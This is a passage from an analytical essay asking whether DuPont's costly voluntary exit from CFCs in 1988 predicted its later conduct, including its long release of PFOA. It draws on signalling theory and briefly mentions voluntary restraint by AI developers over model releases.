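# Costly voluntary safety actions in hazardous industries, and whether they predicted later conduct

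## What is a costly voluntary safety action, and why might it predict conduct?

Firms in dangerous industries sometimes pay for safety when no law requires it. A company may withdraw a profitable product, give away a drug, or cut its emissions further than its permit demands. Customers, regulators and neighbours can seldom see how much a firm cares about safety, so they tend to treat such actions as evidence of how it will behave later. Economists call an observable action a signal when outsiders use it to infer something they cannot see.

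In March 1988 the American chemical company DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs (chlorofluorocarbons), refrigerant and propellant gases that destroy stratospheric ozone, though no rule then required it to. That same year DuPont learned that PFOA (perfluorooctanoic acid), a toxic and very persistent chemical it used to make Teflon, causes cancer in animals, according to *Is Pollution Value-Maximizing?* (Shapira and Zingales, 2026). DuPont had been releasing PFOA around its West Virginia plant since 1951 and continued until 2013, so the CFC decision was a poor guide to the company's general conduct.

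People now ask the same question about AI developers, which have begun to take costly voluntary safety actions of their own. The University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap* recounts that in April 2026 Anthropic decided not to release Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model it had built, to the public because of the model's skill at cyberattack. Such restraint is expensive because a developer recoups much of a model's training cost in the few months after release. The policy writer Dean Ball argues, in a passage that Willison (2026) quotes, that every week of delay shortens that period.

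### How voluntary is voluntary?

A costly voluntary safety action reduces a hazard, costs the firm money or revenue, and goes beyond what the law requires at the time. Overcompliance, such as emitting less than a permit allows, is a common form. Later conduct is what the firm does afterwards about the same hazard or another one, judged from records and not from the firm's statements.

The legal test, which counts an action as voluntary if no law compelled it, is easy to apply but broad. It includes actions a firm takes when no rule is in prospect, when it expects a rule, and when a regulator has threatened one.

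S.C. Johnson, a maker of household products, came fairly close to a free choice when it announced in 1975 that it would phase out CFCs as propellants in its aerosols. The federal ban on that use came in March 1978, according to the EPA's *Regulatory History of CFCs and Other Stratospheric Ozone-Depleting Chemicals (to 1993)* (1993). But the company had reasons besides conscience. Maxwell and Briscoe's *There's Money in the Air* (1997) reports that consumers were already turning against CFC sprays, legislators in a dozen states had introduced bills, and Oregon had passed a ban. Other large consumer companies soon followed S.C. Johnson. A firm that gives up CFCs early under those conditions may gain customers.

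DuPont's announcement that it would stop making CFCs altogether was an action taken ahead of an expected rule. In September 1987 the United States and 22 other countries had signed the Montreal Protocol, an ozone treaty that committed them to halve production of certain CFCs from 1986 levels by 1998. The EPA did not issue its domestic rules until August 1988. A complete exit went well beyond what the treaty required. But according to Maxwell and Briscoe, DuPont's officials recognised that new measurements of ozone loss would soon bring the legal timetable forward. A firm in that position gives up only the profits it would have made between its own exit date and the date the law would have stopped it.

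At the far end of the scale are actions that are voluntary only in a thin sense, because a regulator asks for them while considering how to compel them. *Stratospheric Ozone*, a report by the GAO, the US Congress's audit agency, describes the EPA's November 1988 plan for checking the safety of CFC substitutes. The EPA would urge producers of the leading candidates to submit information on their tests "on a voluntary basis", while evaluating how it might use its powers under the Toxic Substances Control Act to make sure it got the data.

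The useful way to grade an action is therefore to ask what the firm would have had to do anyway, and how soon. Outsiders rarely know this at the time.

### Spence's argument

*Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) gave the standard account of how an outsider can learn something from a costly action. An employer cannot see how productive a job applicant will be but can see how much schooling the applicant has. In Spence's example, less productive applicants are worth 1 to the employer and more productive applicants are worth 2. Schooling takes money, time and effort, and *y* units of it cost the less productive applicants *y* but the more productive ones only *y*/2. The example assumes that schooling does not increase anyone's output.

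Suppose the employer believes that everyone with at least some threshold *y*\* of schooling is worth 2 and everyone else is worth 1, and pays accordingly. Applicants will then choose either no schooling or exactly *y*\*, because any other amount adds cost without raising the wage. A less productive applicant earns 1 without schooling and nets 2 − *y*\* with it, so stays out if *y*\* is greater than 1. A more productive applicant nets 2 − *y*\*/2 with schooling, so enrols if *y*\* is less than 2. If the threshold is between 1 and 2, then, only productive people get the schooling. Each new hire confirms the employer's belief, so the employer keeps it. Spence calls this self-confirming state an equilibrium. If the threshold is below 1, both groups enrol, and if it is above 2, neither does, so schooling no longer tells the groups apart.

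The difference in cost between the two groups matters more here than how high the cost is. Spence shows that if schooling cost both groups the same, an employer could learn nothing from it, however expensive it was.

The argument carries over to safety if we put a careful firm in the place of the productive applicant, a careless firm in the place of the unproductive one, and public trust in the place of the higher wage. Outsiders can tell the two firms apart only under what economists call a separating condition:

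cost to a careful firm < benefit of being trusted < cost to a careless firm

The same safety action can cost a careful firm less than a careless one, as an example with invented numbers shows. Two firms each sell a solvent that can injure the workers who handle it. Withdrawing it would cost either firm $90 million in profit, before counting any spending on safeguards. The careful firm would not sell the solvent without ventilation and health checks worth $50 million, so withdrawal costs it only $40 million overall. The careless firm would have bought no safeguards, so it would lose the full $90 million. If withdrawal earns either firm $60 million worth of trust, in the form of loyal customers and easier permits, the careful firm gains $20 million by withdrawing, while the careless firm would lose $30 million and so keeps selling. An outsider who sees a withdrawal can therefore infer that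 the firm is careful.

Now give both firms a patented substitute that will earn $100 million once the old solvent has gone.

| $ million | Careful firm | Careless firm |
|---|---|---|
| Profit lost on the solvent | 90 | 90 |
| Safeguards no longer needed | −50 | 0 |
| **Cost without a substitute** | **40** | **90** |
| Earnings from the substitute | −100 | −100 |
| **Cost with a substitute** | **−60** | **−10** |

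With the substitute, both firms profit from withdrawal even if it earns them no trust. Both therefore withdraw and can point to $90 million of lost profit, and the outsider learns nothing about either. The signal fails well before withdrawal becomes profitable on its own. Once the substitute earns more than $30 million, withdrawal costs the careless firm less than $60 million, which is less than the trust is worth to it. Spence similarly warns that if education is too productive relative to its cost, everyone invests heavily in it and it may stop working as a signal.

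The headline cost of a safety action is a poor guide to how careful a firm is. What the action shows about the firm depends on its net cost, which is the headline cost minus the firm's gains in sales, goodwill, tax relief or favourable regulation. The action fully separates careful firms from careless ones only if its net cost is negative for careful firms and positive for careless ones. Most real actions will separate them only partly. The likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the action is from a careful firm than from a careless one, measures how far an observer should revise their opinion of the firm.

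Heavy industry differs from Spence's job market in several ways. The example above assumed that trust is worth the same to both firms, but it may be worth more to the careless one. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) analyses how the United States might reassure rival states that it would not use powerful AI to destroy them. It points out that an aggressive state has more to gain from being trusted than a restrained one, since trust gives it time to strike. The aggressive state will therefore copy any gesture whose cost does not depend on what it does later. Similarly, if friendlier inspectors would overlook a second hazard at a careless firm's plant, trust might be worth $100 million to the firm, and it would then withdraw the solvent even with no substitute to sell.

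The job applicants in Spence's model also enter the market only once or rarely, so they have no reputation for honest signalling to protect. A large manufacturer deals with the same regulators for decades, which ought to make it behave better, at least where they can see what it does.

In Spence's model, the employer soon finds out how good each hire is and corrects any mistaken belief. But people outside the company began to learn about the PFOA releases only in the early 2000s, about half a century after they started, and then because of a lawsuit. Spence allows for beliefs that last because no evidence contradicts them, and trust in a firm with a slow-acting chemical can last for the same reason.

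### Four kinds of cost

Whether a careless firm can copy a costly safety action depends a good deal on when the cost falls and whether later behaviour can change it. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) describes two ways political leaders make others believe them. They tie their hands, by arranging to suffer if they break their word, or they sink costs, by spending money at the outset. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek 2020) finds two separate distinctions within this one: whether the cost comes now or later, and whether it depends on what the sender does next. Together these give four types of signal. *Decoding Intentions*, a 2023 brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), applies all four to AI, and they fit the chemical industry at least as well.

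**Tying hands** means making a public commitment that brings a loss only if the sender breaks it. In 1975 DuPont's officials pledged to stop producing CFCs "if credible research demonstrated a significant threat to health or the environment". The pledge was weak because DuPont itself would judge whether the research was good enough. Greenpeace quotes a letter of 4 March 1988 in which DuPont's chairman, Richard Heckert, told US senators that the company stood by the 1975 commitment and that the evidence did not yet call for dramatic cuts. NJIT's *Additional Dates of Interest* places DuPont's announcement of its exit three weeks later. A promise with a date is tighter because anyone can check whether it was kept. The Los Angeles Times' *Food Package Industry to Cut Ozone Threat* reported that 15 makers of foam food containers, when they gave up the most destructive CFCs that April, undertook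 to sign agreements to convert by the end of the year, whereas DuPont had given no timetable.

A **sunk cost** is money the firm pays at the start and cannot get back, whatever it does next. In the 1970s DuPont and other chemical companies put some $3–5 million into university research on whether CFCs harmed the ozone layer. While the research ran, DuPont urged Congress and the agencies to hold off regulating for two or three years. Two more years of sales could easily have been worth more than the grants, so the funding does not look like a pure sunk cost.

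**Installment costs** are future costs that the firm will bear whatever happens. Quek's example is a nuclear base in an allied country, where construction is a sunk cost and upkeep is an installment cost. Similarly, buying a scrubber, which washes pollutants out of chimney gas, is a sunk cost, and running it every day is an installment cost. Quek adds that some installments are irrevocable while others can lapse, and that a promise to pay the kind that can lapse may need a further commitment to support it. DuPont's research on CFC substitutes was an installment that lapsed. By the late 1970s its scientists had identified several replacements, but each was either too toxic or too costly. The company withdrew the funding when estimates of ozone loss fell and the Reagan administration showed little interest in new rules.

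A **reducible cost** is one the firm pays up front but can earn back by keeping its word. Maxwell and Briscoe report that each CFC substitute needed capital investment of hundreds of millions of dollars, and that DuPont expected the new chemicals to sell at five to ten times the cost of the main CFCs. Customers would not pay that price while CFCs were still on sale. A company that had built the plants could therefore recover its money only if CFCs left the market, which made its promise to stop selling CFCs easy to believe. But this also made the company much like the firms with a substitute in the table above, for which giving up CFCs is no evidence of care.

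CSET defines costly signals as statements or actions for which the sender will pay a price if it backs down. This describes tying hands well, but it fits sunk costs less well, because the sender pays those whether or not it backs down. Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, treats tying hands as a form of commitment and sinking costs as signalling in the strict sense. A commitment changes the firm's later incentives, so it can improve predictions about even a careless firm, but only on the subject of the promise. Reducible costs work partly in this way too. Sunk costs don't change later incentives, so they can only provide evidence of character. Predicting how a firm will treat some other hazard requires such evidence, which a careless firm will fake if trust is worth enough to it.

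Quek also tested how people respond to the four types. In December 2017, 1,707 American adults read about a hypothetical country that threatened war over territory and rated how likely it was to carry out the threat. The threat had a cost of 0, 2 or 10, where 10 meant extremely costly. Sunk, tied-hands and installment costs raised credibility only at 10, while reducible costs also raised it at 2. The experiments measured belief and had no later conduct to compare it with, and real actions usually mix the types. But if the public judges firms as it judges hypothetical countries, it may be most willing to believe actions whose costs a firm expects to recover.

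### Three things an action might predict

The easiest forecast is whether a firm will follow through on the same hazard, such as whether DuPont would leave CFCs after announcing that it would. In October 1991 it moved its end dates forward by three to five years, to 1994 for halons (related fire-fighting gases) and 1996 for CFCs, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Accelerate CFC Phase-Out* (1991). Anyone who had trusted the announcement was right, but the head of the EPA was warning at the same time that the government might advance its own deadlines, which weakens the evidence. Once the law requires an action that was voluntary, careful and careless firms have to behave alike, so good conduct no longer helps tell them apart.

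Using one safety action to predict a firm's conduct on other hazards requires a further assumption, that the firm is careful in general and not just in that decision. Spence gives a reason to doubt this when he notes in a footnote that a characteristic can be a signal for some jobs and not others, because its cost may correlate with one kind of ability and not another. For a firm, the cost of care varies with the product. A company may stop making a chemical with thin margins, which costs it little, but refuse to give up a very profitable one, even though its concern for safety hasn't changed. DuPont's record on open, well-publicised issues was already mixed in this way. Maxwell and Briscoe describe a company that backed progressive environmental laws while fighting specific regulations on its own products. In 1980 DuPont broke with its own trade association to endorse a bill that made companies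 pay to clean up abandoned waste sites. When the EPA proposed extending its CFC rules that same year, DuPont helped organise an industry alliance to resist them.

Both forecasts become less reliable over time. Models of signalling usually treat the sender's character as fixed. Patell and Guest call the failure of that assumption the type shift problem, which arises because decision-makers leave and those who stay change their aims. They are writing about governments, but firms' leaders change too. Even an action that perfectly revealed a firm's character might be poor evidence about the people running it two decades later.

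Conduct is hardest to predict when a hazard is hidden, meaning that the firm knows about it and outsiders do not. A firm may take a costly safety action because it cares about harm or because it cares about its reputation. Both motives lead to the same behaviour when the hazard is public, but they can lead to different behaviour when it is hidden. Shapira and Zingales conclude from the PFOA documents that the threat to a firm's reputation deters harms that are immediate, concentrated and certain, but not harms that are delayed, dispersed and probabilistic. Ozone loss was also slow and dispersed, but by 1988 scientists had measured it and newspapers were writing about it. Outsiders did not know about the PFOA in the drinking water near the West Virginia plant. A firm that cared only about its reputation could therefore have given up CFCs and kept quiet about PFOA, and in 1988 nobody outside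 DuPont could have told whether it was such a firm or one that also cared about harm.

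## What did leaving CFCs cost DuPont?

In the mid-1970s DuPont owned more than half of American capacity for making CFCs and nearly a quarter of the world's, according to Maxwell and Briscoe. It sold the gases under the name Freon. They cooled refrigerators and cars, cleaned circuit boards, propelled aerosol sprays and expanded insulating foam, and they were neither toxic nor flammable. The cost of giving them up depends on what DuPont could have earned by continuing to sell them, which changed several times between the first warning in 1974 and the mid-1990s.

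### Resistance, 1974–1985

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs drift into the stratosphere and release chlorine. Chlorine acts as a catalyst, so a single atom can destroy many ozone molecules. With less ozone, more ultraviolet light would reach the ground and cause more skin cancer.

DuPont answered with its conditional pledge to stop production, which Doyle (1991) dates to 1974 in *DuPont's Disgraceful Deeds*. The article is hostile to the company and draws on a report by the campaign group Friends of the Earth. Greenpeace's case study *Du Pont* quotes a newspaper advertisement of 30 June 1975, in which the company said it was "prepared to stop production of the offending compounds" if reputable evidence showed a health hazard. About two weeks later, a trade magazine quoted DuPont's chairman calling the ozone theory "a science fiction tale". A company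 spokesman warned that industries relying on CFCs contributed more than $8 billion a year to the American economy and employed over 200,000 people.

DuPont lost the argument over CFCs in aerosols. S.C. Johnson and other consumer companies dropped CFC propellants, putting as much as a quarter of DuPont's CFC business at risk, and the federal ban of 1978 left American producers with more capacity than they needed. CFC prices rose no faster than inflation for over a decade. European governments rejected the American approach, so the American companies lost ground abroad as well. DuPont later supported limits on CFCs only if they also applied to its foreign competitors.

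In 1979 the National Academy of Sciences forecast that continued CFC use would eventually destroy 16.5 percent of the ozone layer. DuPont replied that "no ozone depletion has ever been detected". In 1980 it published the results of its search for substitutes, which had found several compounds that met its environmental safety criteria and suited some existing uses. According to a Harvard Business School case study cited by Doyle, DuPont spent $3–4 million a year on substitutes in the late 1970s but "practically nothing" from 1981 to 1985.

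### The change of policy, 1986–1987

British scientists reported the Antarctic ozone hole in 1985. By then refrigeration, car air conditioning and foam had more than made up for the lost aerosol sales, and CFC use was growing by several percent a year. In June 1986 two DuPont scientists, Joe Steed and Mac McFarland, began to work out how that growth would affect the ozone layer. It caused significant ozone loss in almost every scenario they tested. Steed also believed that strict American regulation was inevitable unless the industry acted to prevent it. The internal assessment recommended holding production at its existing level, and senior management agreed.

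DuPont announced the change in a September 1986 position statement signed by Joseph Glas, head of its Freon division. The company still saw no immediate hazard in current emissions, but nobody could specify a safe rate of growth, so it now thought it prudent to limit emissions worldwide through a United Nations treaty. Glas added that substitutes could reach the market in volume in about five years if customers or regulators provided the incentive.

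That estimate weakened the industry's best argument for delay. The EPA and environmental groups began pressing for a complete phase-out within ten years, while DuPont preferred twenty or thirty. DuPont then supported the 1987 Montreal Protocol, partly because the likely alternative was a faster phase-out in the United States alone. It told the Senate the same year that there was no imminent crisis to justify the United States acting alone.

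### March 1988 and after

Early in 1988 three senators asked DuPont to honour its pledge and stop making CFCs. Heckert refused in his letter of 4 March, arguing in part that there was "no available measure of the contribution of CFCs to any observed ozone change".

On 15 March, the Ozone Trends Panel, a group of scientists reviewing the measurements, reported that ozone over the northern hemisphere had already fallen by 1.7 to 3 percent, and by up to 6 percent in winter. Earlier models had predicted serious losses only well in the future. McFarland was the panel's only member from industry, so DuPont had a scientist on the panel when Heckert wrote his letter. Once the findings were public, McFarland and Steed advised the head of the Freon division that repairing the stratosphere would require the company to end nearly all CFC production. Management accepted the advice within a week.

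The announcement followed on 24 March. It covered "fully halogenated" CFCs, which contain no hydrogen and are stable enough to reach the stratosphere intact. It left out HCFCs, related gases that do less damage to ozone because they contain hydrogen, and which DuPont hoped to sell as replacements. The announcement set no date, but in April a spokeswoman told the Los Angeles Times that the company expected to phase out most CFCs by the "end of the century" if it could develop nontoxic substitutes and a way to manufacture them.

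For the next two years, DuPont fought efforts to make it phase out CFCs faster. Doyle reports that in 1989 it sent its Freon customers a "Call to Action" urging them to oppose a Senate proposal for a quicker phase-out. In January 1990 it testified that moving the deadline to July 1996 would cause "severe economic and social disruption", according to the Cry Wolf Project, which collects industry warnings about regulation. In 1991 it blocked a shareholder resolution calling for an end to CFC production by 1995.

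In October 1991, DuPont adopted 1996 as its own end date for CFCs. New measurements had shown ozone disappearing faster than expected, and Maxwell and Briscoe report that DuPont executives used new Arctic findings that year to urge the EPA to speed up its timetable. DuPont also introduced its first ozone-safe HFC refrigerants (hydrofluorocarbons, which contain no chlorine) in 1991, according to ACHR News' *Still Developing Environmentally Safer Refrigerants*. The company had called a 1996 deadline disruptive before these refrigerants were on the market.

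### Adding up the cost

DuPont's annual CFC sales can be estimated in two ways. In March 1988, the Los Angeles Times' *Phase-Out of CFCs Poses Challenge to Chemical Industry* valued the market at $2.7 billion a year. DuPont supplied about a quarter of the world's CFCs, which suggests sales of about $675 million. Doyle puts DuPont's 1990 output of the two main CFCs and one HCFC at about 460 million pounds. At roughly $1 a pound, the price reported in the Christian Science Monitor's *Du Pont Does 'The Right Thing' For the Ozone*, that output would have sold for about $460 million, not counting the more profitable solvents.

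Profit matters more than sales, and DuPont had made little profit on CFCs for years because it had to give large customers substantial discounts on CFC-11 and CFC-12, the two most common types. The Montreal Protocol changed this by making CFCs scarce. An analyst quoted in the Christian Science Monitor's *Industry scrambles to find ozone-safe CFC substitutes* estimated that DuPont's CFC profits were 50 percent higher in 1987 than in 1986. The EPA projected that the treaty would bring the five American producers about $7 billion in profit. DuPont made half of America's CFCs, so its share would have been about $3.5 billion if profits were proportional to output.

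This is the best reason to think that leaving was expensive, since DuPont was abandoning a product just as it became lucrative. But a company with no fixed exit date could keep collecting the higher prices for as long as the treaty allowed. Congress also soon took much of the gain. The GAO (1989) advised a House subcommittee on whether the EPA could capture these windfall profits, and that year Congress passed an excise tax on CFCs of $1.37 a pound, rising to $2.65 by 1994. The tax more than doubled what customers paid, which left producers much less room to raise their own prices. Demand was shrinking too. Sales of CFC-12 fell by 46 percent between 1987 and 1990, according to figures published by the UNFCCC, the UN's climate secretariat.

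The dates below, from DuPont's announcements and the EPA chronology, suggest that the company lost very little by leaving before the law required it.

| DuPont's commitment | Its end date for CFCs | The rule at the time | The rule governments later agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | About 2000, if substitutes were ready | Production halved by 1998 | Full phase-out by 2000 (June 1990) |
| October 1991 | 1996 | Full phase-out by 2000 | Full phase-out by 1 January 1996 (November 1992) |

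Both times, governments adopted DuPont's phaseout date before that date arrived, so the company gave up almost no sales in rich countries that the law would ultimately have allowed. DuPont could not be sure of this in 1988, but its officials expected governments to shorten the legal timetable, and their own announcement made that more likely.

The loss was small, and DuPont had the prospect of a better business. DuPont forecast that substitutes would sell for at least five times the price of CFCs, though five times is the top of the range Doyle gives. At that price, DuPont could lose four-fifths of its volume and still take in as much money. The new chemicals cost more to make, but they were hard to make, which would keep out small competitors and support higher margins. Customers could afford the increase because refrigerant is a small part of the price of a refrigerator. Glas spoke of "a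 tremendous market potential" in the CFC sales that regulation was about to eliminate.

DuPont could still have lost the large investment that each substitute needed. The best candidate for refrigeration, HFC-134a, was at least five years from the market and had yet to pass its toxicity tests. A promising solvent had recently failed toxicity tests. DuPont's patents also did not securely cover the full range of substitutes. ACHR News reports that DuPont researchers had filed 20 HFC refrigerant patents by the end of 1989, on an accelerated timetable.

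Some of DuPont's bets on CFC substitutes went badly. Electronics firms switched to water-based cleaning, or to circuit boards that needed no cleaning, before DuPont's replacement solvent was ready. This undercut the most profitable part of its remaining CFC business. DuPont had also planned to meet as much as 40 percent of future CFC demand with HCFCs, but in 1990 Congress limited their use and scheduled an eventual ban on HCFC-22, the most widely used.

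The largest costs of the phase-out fell on people outside DuPont. FMLink's *Dupont wins National Medal of Technology for alternative to ozone-depleting chlorofluorocarbons* values the equipment that depended on CFCs at more than $135 billion. *An industry perspective of the CFC phaseout*, written by an author at DuPont's fluorochemicals division, put the economic costs still to come in the tens of billions. Owners of refrigerators, cars and buildings would pay most of that.

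Calculating the exact net cost would require the Freon division's accounts. Judging from the available figures, DuPont probably expected in March 1988 to make money overall, though there was a real chance it would lose money on the substitutes. A careless company in the same position would have had good reason to make the same announcement, so DuPont's announcement does not meet the separating condition.

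### Science or strategy?

DuPont has always maintained that it followed the science. Heckert said in an interview (Heckert and Bohning, *Richard E. Heckert*, 1994) that the company decided to phase out the worst CFCs three days after receiving the definitive study. He credited this speed to heavy spending on research into substitutes, which he said began soon after the problem came to light and continued throughout. Another DuPont official told Congress that nobody had discussed the financial effects during the week of the decision.

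Maxwell and Briscoe, who interviewed DuPont officials, think the decision was strategic. They believe the company chose its course in 1986, when it saw that an international limit would turn a marginal business into a profitable one, and that the events of March 1988 only sped it up. They also report that DuPont's vice-president for external affairs argued for announcing first because rivals would otherwise do so and take the credit.

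The dates support part of each account. Heckert's description of a quick response is fair, since the public announcement came only nine days after the panel's report. DuPont also moved sooner than the EPA. When the agency proposed rules to implement the Montreal Protocol, its head, Lee Thomas, predicted that the treaty would keep ozone loss within natural variation, according to the Los Angeles Times' *EPA Seeks Curbs on Ozone-Depleting Chemicals*. Thomas first called for a complete phase-out in September 1988, six months after DuPont.

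The Harvard figures show that DuPont spent almost nothing on research in five of the fourteen years between the ozone theory and the exit, which contradicts Heckert's claim that the research was continuous. DuPont has attributed the gap to weaker scientific evidence and the lack of a market for more expensive chemicals. But the Academy's reports that sharply lowered the forecasts appeared in 1982 and 1983, after the cuts had begun. DuPont did cite some scientific doubts from 1980, so the science may have played a part, but the change of government in January 1981 fits the timing better.

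Edgar Woolard, the company's next chief executive, also sounded less convinced than the official account implies. In a 1990 interview that Doyle quotes, two years after the study that Heckert called definitive, Woolard said that "it has not been proven that CFCs are harmful to the ozone", though he thought it fairly probable.

The strategic account is also incomplete, because it does not explain the timing. If DuPont had settled on leaving in 1986, Heckert could have accepted the senators' request on 4 March and taken the credit then. Instead he turned them down and reversed himself within three weeks. The market for substitutes had not changed in that time. The panel's report had changed both what DuPont's scientists believed and what the company could expect from regulators, so the timing alone cannot show which mattered more. The official who testified that nobody discussed money that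 week may well have been telling the truth, because DuPont had studied the commercial side two years earlier. Most plausibly, commercial planning made DuPont willing to leave CFCs, and the panel's report determined when it announced that it would.

### Overcompliance as a way to get rules

DuPont's position in 1988 resembles one that economists have modelled. *A signaling model of environmental overcompliance* (Denicolò, 2008) shows how a firm with no concern for the environment might go beyond the law to bring about stricter law.

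The model has two firms, a government and two periods. Each firm can use a dirty technology or a cleaner, more expensive one. Both firms know how much the clean technology costs, but the government doesn't. The government wants to require the clean technology only if the cost is low, and at first it thinks a high cost is too likely to justify regulating. Firm 1 is better at using the clean technology than its rival. If firm 1 switches voluntarily in the first period, the government may conclude that the cost is low and require the switch in the second. Both firms then face higher costs, but the rival's rise by more, and firm 1 takes some of its customers.

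In Denicolò's main numerical example, the market price is 1 minus total output, and the dirty technology costs nothing to run. The clean technology costs firm 1 *θ* per unit, where *θ* is either 0 or 1/8, and costs its rival *θ* + 1/4. If both firms use the dirty technology, each earns 1/9. Firm 1 earns (1 − 2*θ*)²/9 if only it uses the clean technology and (1¼ − *θ*)²/9 if both firms do. The table scales these profits so that 1/9 becomes 100.

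| Profit | Clean technology is cheap (*θ* = 0) | Clean technology is dear (*θ* = 1/8) |
|---|---|---|
| Firm 1, switching alone | 100 | 56 |
| Firm 1, once the rule applies to both | 156 | 127 |
| The rival, once the rule applies to both | 25 | 14 |

Firm 1 gains from regulation whether the clean technology is cheap or expensive, so the government has no reason to believe the firm if it merely says that compliance is cheap. Switching early is more convincing. If the technology is cheap, switching early costs firm 1 nothing and later raises its profit by 56. If the technology is expensive, firm 1 gives up 44 at the start to gain 27 later, which is worthwhile only if the second period counts for at least 1.65 times as much as the first, perhaps because it lasts longer. Below that ratio, only a firm with cheap technology switches, so the government can safely regulate when it sees firm 1 switch.

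If the future counts for more than that, firm 1 may sometimes switch even when the technology is expensive. The government can then no longer be sure that a switch means the technology is cheap, and it may impose a rule that does more harm than good. Denicolò calls this over-overcompliance. In another equilibrium, firm 1 never switches and the government never regulates.

In this model, a voluntary action can be an honest signal to the government of the cost of complying. It is not evidence that firm 1 has a conscience, because firm 1 cares only about profit in every version of the model.

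Denicolò gives DuPont as an example, and Thomas reacted to its exit much as the government does in the model. He called it an "unmistakable signal" that substitutes could be available in the near future. Maxwell and Briscoe add that industry's position was critical to the 1990 agreement to end CFC production worldwide. Denicolò's other example is the oil company Arco, which developed a cleaner petrol in the 1980s and then supported California rules that the rest of its industry opposed.

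DuPont's case fits the model less closely in other respects. Firm 1 incurs the cost of its signal by actually switching, whereas DuPont in March 1988 had only announced that it would switch and was still making CFCs. Denicolò, following earlier work by Lyon and Maxwell, describes DuPont as breaking away from the industry alliance in the mid-1980s to lobby for regulation. Maxwell and Briscoe say instead that DuPont worked through the alliance and waited for it to declare its position first. They also say that the other large chemical companies gained alongside DuPont, and that the main losers were small producers, especially in developing countries. DuPont's resistance to a faster timetable in 1989 and 1990 also shows that it wanted stricter rules only as fast as it could supply the substitutes.

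### Did DuPont keep its pledge?

DuPont had promised to stop making CFCs if credible research showed a significant threat. On an ordinary reading, the Academy's 1979 forecast met that condition. DuPont objected that nobody had detected any loss of ozone, and in his 1988 letter Heckert still demanded a measurement of the damage CFCs had done. This was a much harder test than the one in the pledge. CFCs stay in the atmosphere for decades, so by the time the damage can be measured, more is already unavoidable.

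DuPont had some reason for caution. Scientific estimates of ozone loss rose and fell, with the Academy's forecasts dropping to as little as 2–4 percent in the early 1980s, and a sudden halt to CFC production would have left millions of refrigerators without coolant. But neither point explains why DuPont nearly stopped looking for alternatives. A company that took its pledge seriously would have wanted a substitute ready in case the evidence turned against CFCs. The research had cost $3–4 million a year, less than 1 percent of the CFC sales estimated above. Cutting it back is better evidence of how much the pledge mattered to DuPont than the exit from CFCs is, because continuing the research would have been cheap and nobody was forcing the company either way.

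DuPont still took years to give up CFCs after March 1988. In 1990 it made about as many pounds of refrigerant as it had made of CFCs in 1977, although the 1990 figure includes an HCFC. In April 1992 it advertised that it would stop selling CFCs "as soon as possible", but only in the United States and other developed countries. DuPont honoured its pledge in the sense that it committed itself to leaving the business once it accepted the evidence. But it had reserved the right to judge that evidence itself, and took more than a decade to accept it.

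### What the exit predicted

Besides leaving CFCs as it had announced, DuPont took steps that no rule yet required. In 1990 it began buying back used CFCs from customers, including gas made by its competitors, and paid the freight. This, too, had a commercial return, because recycled CFCs were exempt from the new tax and could be resold at the price of new ones.

DuPont's 1988 announcement was a poorer guide to whether it would support strict limits on other gases that harm ozone. In 1990 the company told Congress to be sceptical of claims that other technologies could replace HCFCs in the near term, and warned that even the possibility of regulation would discourage investment. It was right that the world needed some stopgap, and by 1991 it had accepted controls on the most damaging HCFCs, but only after Congress had legislated.

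HFCs do not harm ozone, but they warm the climate, and HFC-134a is a more powerful greenhouse gas than carbon dioxide by weight. DuPont knew that this kind of problem could arise, because its 1986 statement had discussed the warming caused by CFCs. It still built its new business on HFCs, and by January 1991 General Motors had committed to using HFC-134a in its 1994 cars. HFCs were still an improvement, because CFCs both warm the climate and destroy ozone. ACHR News' *DuPont Starts Plant Production* (2004) reports that DuPont was expanding the business and had begun making HFC blends in China under its own patents.

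DuPont's wider record on climate was mixed. Rome (2019), in *DuPont and the Limits of Corporate Environmentalism*, notes that the company briefly belonged to the Global Climate Coalition, an industry group that opposed climate legislation. He concludes that DuPont became much more sustainable after 1989 but still had a poor record in some areas. The company eventually developed HFO-1234yf as a successor to HFC-134a. In a company release carried by ThomasNet, *DuPont Fluorochemicals Continues Leadership to Address Climate Change*, it described itself as the leading supplier of HFO-1234yf, which has 99.9 percent less warming potential than HFC-134a.

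DuPont acted fairly consistently across these products. It gave up a harmful refrigerant, or backed rules against it, when it had a more valuable replacement coming and expected governments to close the market for the old one. When either condition was missing, it defended what it was selling or stopped looking for something better. This pattern is drawn from a handful of decisions and is easier to see in hindsight, but it would have predicted DuPont's behaviour on HCFCs and HFCs better than a belief that the company had put the environment first. It would also have given little reason to expect restraint over PFOA, which no government was then moving to restrict.

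## Why did DuPont keep releasing PFOA?

DuPont used PFOA to steady the chemical reaction that produces Teflon. Its Washington Works plant, on the West Virginia side of the Ohio River, released PFOA through outflow pipes and smokestacks, and trucks carried more of it to unmarked landfills. By 2003 the plant had released over 1.7 million pounds. Researchers can study the company's reasons because lawyers suing it obtained thousands of its internal documents. Shapira and Zingales use these documents to reconstruct a decision that DuPont's managers faced in May 1984, four years before the company announced its exit from CFCs.

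### What the company knew by 1984

By the early 1960s DuPont's chief toxicologist had found that PFOA enlarged the livers of rats and rabbits. In 1978 a company doctor noted raised liver enzymes in workers' blood, and a year later DuPont's laboratory reported that the chemical ulcerated rats' eyes and killed dogs. By then the company also knew that PFOA does not break down in nature and that small repeated doses build up in the body.

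3M, which supplied DuPont's PFOA, reported in 1981 that rats exposed to it in the womb had developed eye and nostril defects. DuPont moved its female workers out of the PFOA unit and began to monitor the babies of seven who were pregnant. Two of the seven babies had defects of the eyes and nostrils. DuPont had treated a rate of one in five as alarming in its own monitoring guidelines, but it did not alert the authorities or the plant's neighbours.

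Three years later, managers heard a milder account. *C-8 Meeting Summary* (Schmid, 1984), titled with DuPont's name for PFOA, described the May meeting to two DuPont colleagues and included the charts shown there. According to one chart, the chemical did not cause birth defects, mutations or cancer. Another dated the finding on birth defects to studies completed in March 1982. *Meeting with 3M on C-8 (FC-143)* (DuPont, 1982) records that DuPont's toxicologists met 3M in Chicago that February to discuss a rat study and a rabbit study.

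Seven births are too few to prove much, and Shapira and Zingales accept that DuPont was uncertain about the scale of the harm. But the charts put PFOA's half-life in human blood at two years, meaning half of a dose would still be there after two years. They also showed that DuPont had set an exposure limit for workers but none for the public.

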